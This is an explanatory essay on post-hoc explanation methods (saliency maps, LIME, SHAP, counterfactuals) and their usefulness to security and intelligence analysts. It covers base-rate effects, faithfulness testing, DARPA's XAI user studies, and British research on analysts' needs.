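# Explanation methods for threat assessment and intelligence analysis

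## Post-hoc explanations and what an analyst needs from them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Banks, border agencies and network defenders run classifiers (models that sort items into classes such as "malicious" and "harmless") over far more files, payments, images and connections than people could review. The classifier scores each item and flags those above a threshold, and an analyst decides what to do about each flag. The explanation attached to a flag is supposed to help with that decision.

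In computer security, the analyst usually works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks and investigates alerts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, asked SOC analysts about their alarms and called for tools that generate interpretable, meaningful alarms, so that analysts can react promptly. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, write that someone triaging a flagged file has to know why the model flagged it, whether the model relies on malicious behaviour or on an accident of the dataset, and whether the same explanation would hold for similar files.

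The "accident of the dataset" is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the threat itself. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. This would be hard to notice from the predictions alone, but obvious to anyone who saw "patient ID" at the top of a list of reasons. They also name terrorism detection as a use where acting on a prediction in blind faith could be catastrophic.

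### Why most flags are false

Suppose a classifier examines 1,000,000 items, of which 100 are real threats. It detects 99% of the threats and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless items. It therefore flags 99 threats and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless items, so only about 1% of the 10,098 flags the analyst receives are real threats.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{threat}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{P(\text{threat})\,P(\text{flag}\mid\text{threat})}{P(\text{threat})\,P(\text{flag}\mid\text{threat})+P(\text{harmless})\,P(\text{flag}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

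When threats are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. People tend to ignore this rarity when they estimate the answer, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the rule to an imagined computer installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% at that same false-alarm rate only lowers the share to 58%, so the share depends more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Axelsson expected a security officer facing mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all. He noted that people who work in security have long known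 this about ordinary electronic alarms, which are best circumvented during the day, when the staff are used to false alarms and more likely to be lax.

*Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) still opens with this point because overall accuracy hides it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that researchers report precision (the share of flags that are real threats) and recall (the share of real threats that the classifier flags), and that they discuss false positives in relation to the base rate so that readers can see the workload.

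An explanation is useful if it helps the analyst separate the 99 true flags from the 9,999 false ones. Suppose one kind of explanation, such as one that attributes a flag mostly to a string found mainly in attackers' tools, appears on half of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. About 50 true flags and 500 false ones would then have that explanation, so one in eleven would be a real threat. That is roughly nine times the rate in the raw queue, though most of those flags are still false. An explanation that looks the same on true and false flags doesn't change the odds, however clear and well designed it is.

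The method computes the explanation from the same model and input as the flag, so the explanation adds no new evidence about the item. It can help analysts apply their own knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues' central argument is that people know things about their field that the model does not encode, and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction if they can see what it was based on.

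### How the methods work

**Gradient saliency maps.** A saliency map is an image overlay that marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from the simple case. If a class score were just a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would rank the pixels. A deep network's score $S_c(I)$ for class $c$ and image $I$ is nothing like a weighted sum, but very close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear approximation works:

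$$S_c(I)\approx w^{\top}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

To get $w$, the method runs the image through the network and makes one backward pass from the score for the class of interest. Training a network uses the same calculation, but here it yields a derivative for each pixel. The method then discards the sign, keeps the largest value across the colour channels, and displays the result as brightness.

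A bright pixel therefore means that a tiny change there would move the score a lot, not that the pixel made the model classify the object as a tank. Where the score has levelled off, a group of pixels can be essential to the classification and still have derivatives near zero. Because the map drops the derivative's sign, the viewer also cannot tell whether brightening that pixel in the image would raise or lower the score.

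The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that raw maps of this kind tend to be noisy and describes a popular alternative, Grad-CAM. This method uses the feature maps of a late layer in the network, which are coarse grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid, averages it over the grid to get a single weight, sums the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero. Software then stretches the resulting heatmap to the size of the image. The heatmap is smoother than a raw map but has lower resolution.

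**LIME.** Feature attributions are lists of numbers that give each input feature a share of the credit for one output. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, produces them for any classifier at all, because it only needs to submit inputs and read off scores. It starts by cutting the item into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It makes many altered copies (5,000, for instance) with random parts switched off, and collects the classifier's score for each. Then it fits a simple linear model $g$ to those scores, choosing the weights that minimise

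$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for the altered copy $z$, $z'$ records which parts of the original item $x$ that copy kept, and $D$ is the distance between $z$ and $x$. Copies closer to $x$ count for more. LIME limits how many parts can have a nonzero weight, and the nonzero weights are the explanation.

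The explanation depends heavily on the settings. The width $\sigma$ sets how close to the item counts as near, and if the classifier's behaviour is highly nonlinear even close to the item, no linear model will fit it well. The choice of parts can also make the true explanation impossible to express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where the presence or absence of patches cannot represent the sepia tone. They suggest estimating how well the linear model fits and showing the estimate to the user.

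**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their attributions on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players and the model's score is the payoff. Write $v(S)$ for the score when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $N$ for the full set of $n$ features. The credit for feature $i$ is

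$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the score when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in the score when $i$ is revealed, taken over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

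With two features, A and B, the whole calculation fits in a small table. In this example, the score is 0.1 when neither feature is known, 0.5 when only A is known, 0.3 when only B is known, and 0.9 when both are known.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two credits sum to 0.8, which equals the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with this property and two other reasonable ones: an absent feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

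Without A, the score would have been 0.6 lower, since B alone gives 0.3, but an analyst who sees "A: 0.5" could easily assume a difference of 0.5. On their own, A adds 0.4 and B adds 0.2. Together they add 0.8, and the Shapley rule splits the extra 0.2 evenly between them. The final pair of numbers doesn't show that the two features worked in combination, which may be the interesting part in a security setting (for example, a script that reads passwords *and* opens an outside connection).

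Most classifiers cannot score an item with some of its features missing, so SHAP has to fill in the missing features to get a score like "0.5 with A alone". Interventional SHAP uses values from other items in the data, regardless of the known features' values. Conditional SHAP uses values typical of items that share the known features' values.

With $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing features, the interventional score is $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$ and the conditional score is $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional score but, because it is hard to compute, approximated it by treating the features as independent, which gives the interventional score. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the interventional score is the right one, since the question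 is what the model does when someone changes its inputs. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, see problems with either choice, and both scores can mislead when features depend heavily on one another, as they do in executable files. Other variants exist too, and Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, work with eight. Two SHAP charts for the same flag can therefore disagree even when both are computed correctly.

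A **counterfactual explanation** describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. For an intrusion alert, the explanation might be that 40 megabytes of outgoing traffic, instead of 900, would not have raised the alarm.

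To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered input $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ and that gets the desired score $y'$:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises missing the target score and the second penalises distance. The program solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and solves again until the score is near enough to the target. The paper suggests measuring distance by dividing the absolute change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. A change to a volatile feature therefore adds less to the distance than an equal change to a stable one. This measure also favours counterfactuals that alter only one or two features, which people can read. Starting the search from several random points gives several counterfactuals for the same case.

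The search for a counterfactual can return impossible values, such as 0.3 for a feature that must be 0 or 1. The remedy is to run the search with the feature fixed at each permitted value in turn and keep the solution nearest the original input. Other impossible inputs are harder to catch. For example, "this program with a tenth of its code section" may well be off-manifold, meaning an artificial input that could not occur in real data. A feature missing from a counterfactual may still have mattered, because each counterfactual describes only one way to change the output.

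The loan applicant and the analyst want different things from all this. The applicant hopes to change the outcome. The analyst wants to judge it, and a flag that would vanish after some trivial change is a reason for doubt. (An attacker is in the applicant's position. The smallest change that clears a malware flag is also a recipe for evasion, and the paper itself observes that the search is essentially the one researchers use to fool classifiers.)

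The last common form is the written rationale, which gives reasons for an output in sentences, now usually generated by a language model. No formula connects these reasons to the computation that produced the flag.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model actually used to reach its output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating the two. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, for instance when a judge takes it for the real reasoning behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote is a likely source of such explanations, because its training rewards sounding like a person giving reasons.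 Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that calling a model inherently interpretable, meaning simple enough that its own rule serves as the explanation, is a claim that needs the same checking.

The usual check on faithfulness is deletion. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes how it works for images. The tester ranks the pixels by the explanation, blanks out the top-ranked ones, has the model score the image again, and continues down the ranking. If the explanation identified the pixels the model relied on, the score should fall steeply. In the two-feature example above, removing A lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3 and removing B lowers it only to 0.5, so a ranking with A on top passes.

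A half-blanked image resembles nothing in the training data, and *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) warns that beyond some point the model's score for it is no longer reliable. A drop in the score might mean that the deleted pixels mattered or only that the image has become unusual. *Smaller is Better* (2025) uses a version of the test called ROAD, which replaces the deleted parts with noisy estimates of what was there. SHAP raises the same question of how to fill in missing features, and a test that fills gaps the same way as the explanation it examines will tend to favour that explanation. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, every test is a proxy, and the results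 can vary between tasks and models.

Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness, because experienced analysts can rate how convincing each explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that these ratings do not measure faithfulness, since raters who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Analysts may even mark an explanation down for being faithful. If a malware detector relies on a shortcut, such as the compiler's timestamp, a faithful explanation would put the timestamp first. Experts would find that absurd and rate the explanation poorly, even though they would benefit greatly from knowing about the shortcut.

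Testing whether an explanation helps analysts make decisions requires an experiment with people. Analysts judge some cases with the model's score alone and comparable cases with the score plus an explanation, and the experimenter compares how often they are right. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues included this kind of no-explanation condition in their trials with fraud analysts. The experimenter has to count missed threats and needless escalations separately, because in the queue of 10,098 flags, an analyst who dismissed everything without looking would be right 99% of the time but miss every threat the classifier had caught.

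A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. An analyst clearing a queue might accept such a system, but someone who had to justify a detention or repair the model could not.

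### Trusting a flag too much

Overreliance means following a model's output when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than the evidence warrants. Experimenters can measure overreliance directly, as the share of the model's errors that people follow, but they have to infer automation bias because it is a disposition. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) calls trust that exceeds the model's accuracy "misuse", and contrasts it with appropriate trust, which users have when they can tell the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones and act accordingly.

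The distinction matters when 99% of flags are false. An analyst who believed every flag in the example would make 9,999 mistakes, and one who believed none would make 99, each of them potentially far more serious. An explanation that makes every flag somewhat more convincing only leads the analyst to dismiss fewer true flags and believe more false ones. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues look for automation bias by comparing analysts' confidence with their accuracy. The warning sign is that explanations make an analyst surer of his decisions without making more of them right.

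## DARPA's explainable AI programme and what intelligence analysts ask for

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Its planners had two kinds of user in mind: operators who send drones or other autonomous systems on missions, and intelligence analysts. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe an analyst who receives recommendations from software that searches large data collections and needs to understand why it recommended a certain activity for further investigation.

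### The analyst's problem, as DARPA set it

DARPA called the analyst's half of the programme "data analytics". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for research teams that wanted to bid, describes a classifier that picks items of interest, such as a scene of two trucks loading, out of a mass of images, video and other data, and explains why it picked them. The analyst then decides which recommendations to pursue and which are false alarms.

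This resembles the queue of 10,098 flags in the earlier example, but Gunning and Aha add two complications. The data drift over time, so a model that worked last year may fail on this year's material. The analyst is also usually testing a hypothesis, and has to decide whether each recommended item supports or contradicts it. Even a correctly classified item may be irrelevant to the analyst's question.

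DARPA funded eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. Eight of the eleven worked on the analyst's problem. DARPA expected each of the eleven to take one of three technical approaches.

"Deep explanation" meant changing a deep network so that its internal features correspond to things people can name. A team at Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could explain that it called an object a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. Another version of deep explanation trains a second network to write explanations for the first, much as networks are trained to caption photographs. Gunning and Aha note that the second network would not explicitly identify the features the first one used. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausible but unfaithful explanations therefore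 applies to the second network's output.

"Interpretable models" meant replacing the opaque model with a more structured one, such as a list of if-then rules. "Model induction" meant treating the model as a black box, experimenting on it, and inferring a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. LIME was DARPA's own example of this. The company Charles River Analytics extended this approach by adding whole concepts to the input or removing them, then building a causal model of how each one affected the output. Only model induction and some of the deep explanation work produced post-hoc explanations.

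DARPA wanted all three routes because it assumed that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain. Its much-copied graph of this trade-off is labelled "notional", meaning that it was drawn to illustrate the idea, not plotted from measurements. But by the end of the programme, some teams had evidence that training a system to produce explanations sometimes made it more accurate, because the training gives it extra information to learn from.

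### Five measures of a good explanation

The 2016 briefing by Gunning listed five ways to measure whether an explanation works:

- User satisfaction, which is how clear and useful people say the explanation is.
- The user's mental model, which covers whether people understand individual decisions, know the system's strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do next.
- Task performance, which is whether people make better decisions with the explanation.
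- Trust, meaning whether people go on to use the system when they should and not otherwise.
- Correctability, or whether people can find and fix the system's errors. DARPA marked this one "extra credit".

In their 2019 table of measures, Gunning and Aha leave out correctability and add the "goodness" of an explanation, which an evaluator judges against criteria set in advance.

None of the five directly tests faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation matches the model's computation. The mental-model test comes closest, because someone who has learned from an unfaithful explanation should predict the model's outputs badly, at least in cases where the false account and the true one would lead to different outputs. An unfaithful explanation can still pass if the test includes no such cases.

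The plan for the experiments was sound. Each team was to compare four conditions: its system with explanations, the same system without them, the same system with partial explanations, and a standard system not designed to provide explanations. The last condition was needed because a team might make its model less accurate in order to make it explainable, and then show that explanations help people use the weaker model. Only a comparison with the best ordinary model would show whether users had gained anything overall.

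### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Researchers guided some 1,900 of them through the experiment in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. DARPA had wanted the teams to compete on common test problems, but it came to think that a wide range of problems would teach it more. This meant nobody could rank the teams' explanations against one another. The programme's evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory, instead scored how well each team had designed its study.

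Charles River Analytics ran its final study in StarCraft II, a video game in which players command armies in real time. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up. The player defends a base with two groups of five marines against waves of three attackers, and can command both groups or hand one to an AI that sometimes fails. Each surviving marine earns 20 points, and the base's supply depot earns up to 100 more.

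The researchers had rigged the AI to perform poorly in about a third of the waves. Under one hidden rule, it would stop attacking and walk towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The player therefore had to decide when to rely on the AI, a small version of the decision an analyst faces.

Participants played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI after studying explanations of its past actions. For each action, the interface showed which facts about the situation had led to it, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map. After the explanations, participants understood the AI better and scored higher. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations. Besides choosing when to use the AI, some players who had worked out the hidden rule positioned their own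 marines to draw the enemy out of the bottom left quarter, so that the AI would not fail.

This is a good result for explanations, although the article gives only its direction and leaves the full findings to another publication. The conditions were also very favourable. The AI failed repeatedly in the same ways, following rules that a person could state in a sentence, whereas a malware detector's errors can rarely be described so briefly. Participants also received a tutorial in which they read explanations aloud and reflected on what they meant.

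Even so, Druce and colleagues had trouble with what they call "impressively wrong mental models". Some participants saw a few failures, declared the AI terrible and did not want to use it. Others understood an explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. These explanations were correct, as was the compiler timestamp in the earlier malware example. Many participants described the AI as if it were a person scared of the big enemies.

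In an earlier attempt, the same team trained an AI to play Amidar, an old Atari game, about as well as a person. It appeared to dodge enemies cleverly, but their explanation software could not produce a sensible account of why it moved as it did. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect the AI instead of the software. They tested it by removing enemies from the game, or by colouring in parts of the board that the AI would normally have coloured in itself, and its score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for choosing between moves, so there was no strategy to explain. An analyst could use this kind of failure as a warning, but only if the explanation method can fail to produce an explanation, and LIME and SHAP return a list of numbers even for a model like this one.

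The team also found that many different changes to the situation would have changed the AI's action, so someone has to decide which counterfactuals to show. The same problem applies to any alert. Druce and colleagues illustrate it with a philosophers' example in which flowers die because nobody waters them. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people take only the gardener's omission as an explanation. Nobody yet knows how to automate that judgement in general.

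*From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University, reports an experiment comparing kinds of explanation. The 124 participants watched an AI-controlled tank decide which quarter of a simple game board to attack. One group saw no explanations. A second saw saliency maps, which marked the parts of the board the AI was attending to. A third saw bars that split the AI's expected reward for each option into types, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

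Before each of 14 decisions, the participants predicted what the AI would do, and at the end they wrote down how they thought it worked. Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw none. The reward bars helped participants predict the AI's next move more than the saliency maps did, but the success rate varied widely from decision to decision in every group, and there was no sign that anyone improved with practice.

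So a combination of explanations helped people describe the AI but did not reliably help them predict its behaviour. Prediction is arguably closer to what an analyst needs, because a general understanding of a classifier is of limited use to someone who cannot tell whether it is wrong about the item in front of them.

Dodge and colleagues suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the AI because it had no coherent model of its own game. They built a new AI that plans by looking ahead, and showed people its search tree, a diagram of the moves it considered and the outcomes it predicted. In a comparison of 22 students, the 11 who saw the tree made 48 remarks about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanation, while the 11 who saw a version with no look-ahead made 20. These are counts of remarks from a qualitative study, so they mainly show that the tree gave people more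 information to draw on.

The same Oregon team next changed how people use an explanation, rather than the explanation itself. It adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s as a structured discussion of what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen, why, and what soldiers can learn from it. In the version for AI, a person predicts what the AI should do for each decision, then describes what it did and why, and then suggests what it should have done differently.

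Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the procedure on 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a course in AI. All of them watched the same AI lose the same StarCraft II game and saw the same search-tree explanations, which contained ten known flaws in the AI's reasoning. In one, the AI expected two new troops of a certain type, although its only building for making them could produce just one per round. The researchers had found the flaws in the AI's real behaviour and exaggerated the ones that were too small to notice. Participants had to mark and describe anything they thought was a problem.

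| | With the review procedure (33 people) | Without it (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten flaws found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real flaws | 18% | 12% |

The procedure nearly tripled the share of flaws that people found, without making their reports less accurate. Both groups had the explanations, so the study measures the value of the procedure, not of the explanations. The group without the procedure missed 92% of the flaws, even though they had a full account of the AI's reasoning in front of them. Their situation is closer to ordinary practice, in which a tool displays an explanation without further guidance.

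The better group still missed more than three quarters of the known flaws, and over 80% of the problems it reported were not among them. The researchers had also told participants in advance that the AI would lose and that their job was to find problems, a hint that an analyst doesn't have. The review is also slow. Participants could spend from 10 to 40 minutes on each of the two decisions they examined, and at ten minutes each, one person would need about 1,680 hours to review a queue of 10,098 flags. The method makes more sense for deciding whether to adopt a classifier, or for reviewing a sample of its flags every month, than for clearing the queue.

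It is hard to tell which part of the procedure produced the result, because Khanna and colleagues tested all the parts together. People in the review group answered more questions, had to finish one part of the diagram before moving to another, and could label the flaws they found. Khanna and colleagues think the labels may have helped people notice patterns.

### How far the tests were from intelligence work

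None of these studies recruited intelligence analysts or used intelligence data. This was partly by design, because Gunning's briefing had said that "surrogate users" would test the systems. The data that Gunning and Aha list for the programme's first phase include photographs of pedestrians, cooking scenes, films, social media posts and Atari games. The nearest thing to an analyst's material was probably xView, a public collection of satellite images, which the team at Berkeley planned to use. Another team, at the Palo Alto Research Center, intended to try its drone system on drone operators and analysts. (IARPA, the intelligence agencies' own research funder, later ran a programme on explaining who wrote an anonymous text.)

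Gamers are like most analysts in that they know their field and are not AI specialists. The game is a worse match for analysts' work, because a StarCraft player sees the score at the end of each wave and soon learns whether trusting the AI was a mistake, while an analyst who dismisses a true flag may never find out. The rigged AI also failed about one time in three, whereas 99% of the flags in the earlier example are false. A person who has learned when to doubt a mostly reliable helper has not necessarily learned how to find the one real threat among a hundred flags.

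British research on the subject has started with the analysts. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence* reports on one such study, which concluded that machine learning could help analysts sift and prioritise large amounts of data, but that the people introducing it need to understand analysts' real working environments well.

### Explanation as common ground

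In 2021 the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), a British research centre partly funded by the UK security and intelligence agencies, published a report by Baber, McCormick and Apperley of the University of Birmingham. The summary, *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis*, treats explanation as the process by which two parties establish and maintain common ground, agreeing on which features of a situation deserve attention and why they are relevant.

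The report distinguishes three levels of relevance. A "cluster" is a group of features that typically occur together. A "belief" is a reason they would occur together. A "policy" justifies the belief and connects it to action.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a classifier scores ships for sanctions evasion, and a SHAP chart accompanies one of its flags:

| Feature | This ship | Credit |
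|---|---|---|
| Average score in the training data | | 0.50 |
| Gap in position reports | 9 hours | +0.21 |
| Time since the ship changed its flag | 3 weeks | +0.12 |
| Age of the company that owns it | 5 months | +0.08 |
| Score | | 0.91 |

At best, the chart provides a cluster: a long transponder gap, a new flag and a new owner. The belief would be that smugglers turn off their transponders to hide visits to forbidden ports, and change flags and owners to evade investigators. The policy might be that a ship with this history justifies ordering satellite pictures of the port. An experienced analyst fills in the belief and the policy in a second or two, without noticing that they did not come from the model.

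CREST's *AI and System Developers*, a short guide for people who build such tools, warns about this. People are very good at finding a rationale for any combination of features, particularly if it fits a story they already had in mind, so a short list of reasons can end up confirming their expectations. The guide also warns that saliency maps are easy to read but can leave users with a wrong idea of the system's strategy. It recommends that analysts work with "what if" questions where possible. In the ship example, an analyst could shorten the gap to two hours and see whether the flag disappears, which at least gives a result that could contradict the analyst's story.

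The CREST report ends with five guidelines. An explanation should include the relevant causes and features, suit its audience, involve the person receiving it, and where necessary give that person something to act on. CREST's *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves* adds that it should account for the consequences of a decision. The guidelines come from the report's framework, not from a trial, so they are best read as hypotheses about what would help. The Oregon results fit one of them, since the review procedure worked by involving people in the explanation. A fixed bar chart meets perhaps one and a half of the five, because it lists only the features the model has and gives causes only for the score.

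### What officials wanted to know

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, studied what happens when analysts pass on conclusions that rest partly on machine learning. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the work. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and assessment staff. They also ran a simulated election security crisis in which 16 senior officials received invented but technically plausible classifier output.

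The officials scrutinised this output much harder than they normally scrutinised other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of models that nobody could interpret, so they asked for corroborating evidence that a person could read and check. A minority also wanted technical details, such as how the developers had trained the models, how well the models had performed in tests, and how people had used the system before. The officials trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They thought its output alone could justify an investigation or guide further information gathering, but not high-stakes action.

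This amounts to a sensible rule for flags, and it requires little of post-hoc explanations. An attribution chart adds no new evidence, so it cannot corroborate the flag, but it can show the analyst where to look for corroboration. In the ship's case, the chart points to the nine-hour gap, and the analyst can ask a colleague whether a satellite passed over during those hours.

Hughes and colleagues mention LIME and SHAP among the techniques that could help users understand a model. For large language models, their interviewees instead wanted accurate citation of sources, so that analysts can check them.

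The study also describes how analysts should report uncertainty to ministers. Analysts should have access to several technical measures, including error rates and the origin of the training data. They should reduce these to two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its past consistency, then combine them into a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating feeds into the standard wording that British assessments use for probability. The minister sees a sentence in ordinary English, with technical detail available on request. One interviewee thought that reading a report should require no skill.

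The final rating in this scheme describes the model's output in general, so two flags from the same model could receive the same rating even if one is based on a real sign of smuggling and the other on a shortcut feature. Explanations of individual flags could be most valuable here, provided they are faithful, because the analyst could mark down the flag based on the shortcut feature before combining it with anything else.

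More explanation also has drawbacks. One interviewee feared that detail about a tool could lead decision-makers to give its output more weight and discard other sources. Checking an AI's output by hand can also use up the time the AI saved. The study deliberately left out some questions, including adversarial attacks on the models and the use of AI output to justify investigations or warrant applications, where a court might demand reasons.

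The evidence is limited in places. Sixteen officials took part in one exercise, knowing that researchers were watching. This can show what such people say they want, but nobody in the study measured whether they would make better decisions if they got it.

### An attribution chart against Directive 203

US intelligence agencies have had written standards for analysis since well before the current wave of AI. As Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman explain in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, official inquiries blamed the agencies for failures over the attacks of September 11, 2001 and over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The reforms that followed included Intelligence Community Directive 203, which contains nine standards of "analytic tradecraft". An analyst's report has to meet them whether or not a classifier contributed to it, so they are a useful test of what the ship's attribution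 chart would add to one.

The directive tells analysts to describe the quality and credibility of the underlying sources, data and methods. The chart shows that a nine-hour gap in position reports added 0.21 to the score. It doesn't show who recorded the gap, or whether the ship switched off its transponder, sailed out of range of the receivers, or dropped out of the data because of a software fault. An analyst who wrote "the model relied on the gap" would have described part of the model's method but not the source. To help analysts describe the source, the tool would have to link each feature to the records behind it. This traceability depends more on good record-keeping than on Shapley values.

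Analysts have to state how likely their judgement is and explain the basis for their uncertainty. In the directive's vocabulary, "very likely" means 80 to 95% and "almost no chance" means 1 to 5%. A score of 0.91 seems to correspond to "very likely".

Suppose, though, that the developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of smugglers and honest ships, as the average score of 0.50 suggests, and that only one ship in 500 at sea is a smuggler. Even if the score was a perfectly good probability for the training data, it has to be adjusted to the real proportion. In the training data the odds were 0.91 to 0.09, or about 10 to 1. Because the two groups were equally large there, those odds measure the strength of the evidence alone. Multiplying them by the true starting odds of 1 to 499 gives

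$$\frac{0.91}{0.09}\times\frac{1}{499}\approx 0.02$$

so the probability that this ship is a smuggler is about 2%. The right phrase is "almost no chance". Nothing in the chart would tell the analyst this, because its credits only divide up the score, and they add up to 0.91 just as neatly when the score is misleading.

The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. An analyst can have high confidence that something is unlikely. The chart has no equivalent of confidence. It also usually shows no margin of error for its credits, even though LIME's credits can change from one run to the next because LIME generates its altered copies at random.

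**Assumptions.** Another standard requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. The chart shows the nine hours, which are data, beside a 0.21 that depends on how SHAP filled in the missing features. A reader who doesn't know this will probably take both numbers for facts about the ship.

The directive calls for analysis of alternatives, meaning other explanations of the evidence that could change the conclusion. Counterfactual explanations mostly don't help with this, because they change the evidence instead of explaining it differently. For example, a counterfactual might be that the model would not have flagged this ship if the gap had been two hours instead of nine. The analyst needs another explanation for the nine-hour gap, such as the crew hiding the ship's position from pirates. A classifier that has never been given information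 about pirates cannot suggest this. A counterfactual can still show which fact the flag depends on, so that the analyst knows which one needs an innocent explanation.

Analysts must also say how and why a judgement differs from earlier ones on the subject. Suppose the same ship scored 0.40 in the spring. Comparing the two charts would help if the ship's behaviour had changed since then. But if the developers had retrained the model, the charts could differ even though the ship had done nothing new. An analyst would need to know which version of the model produced each score to tell these cases apart.

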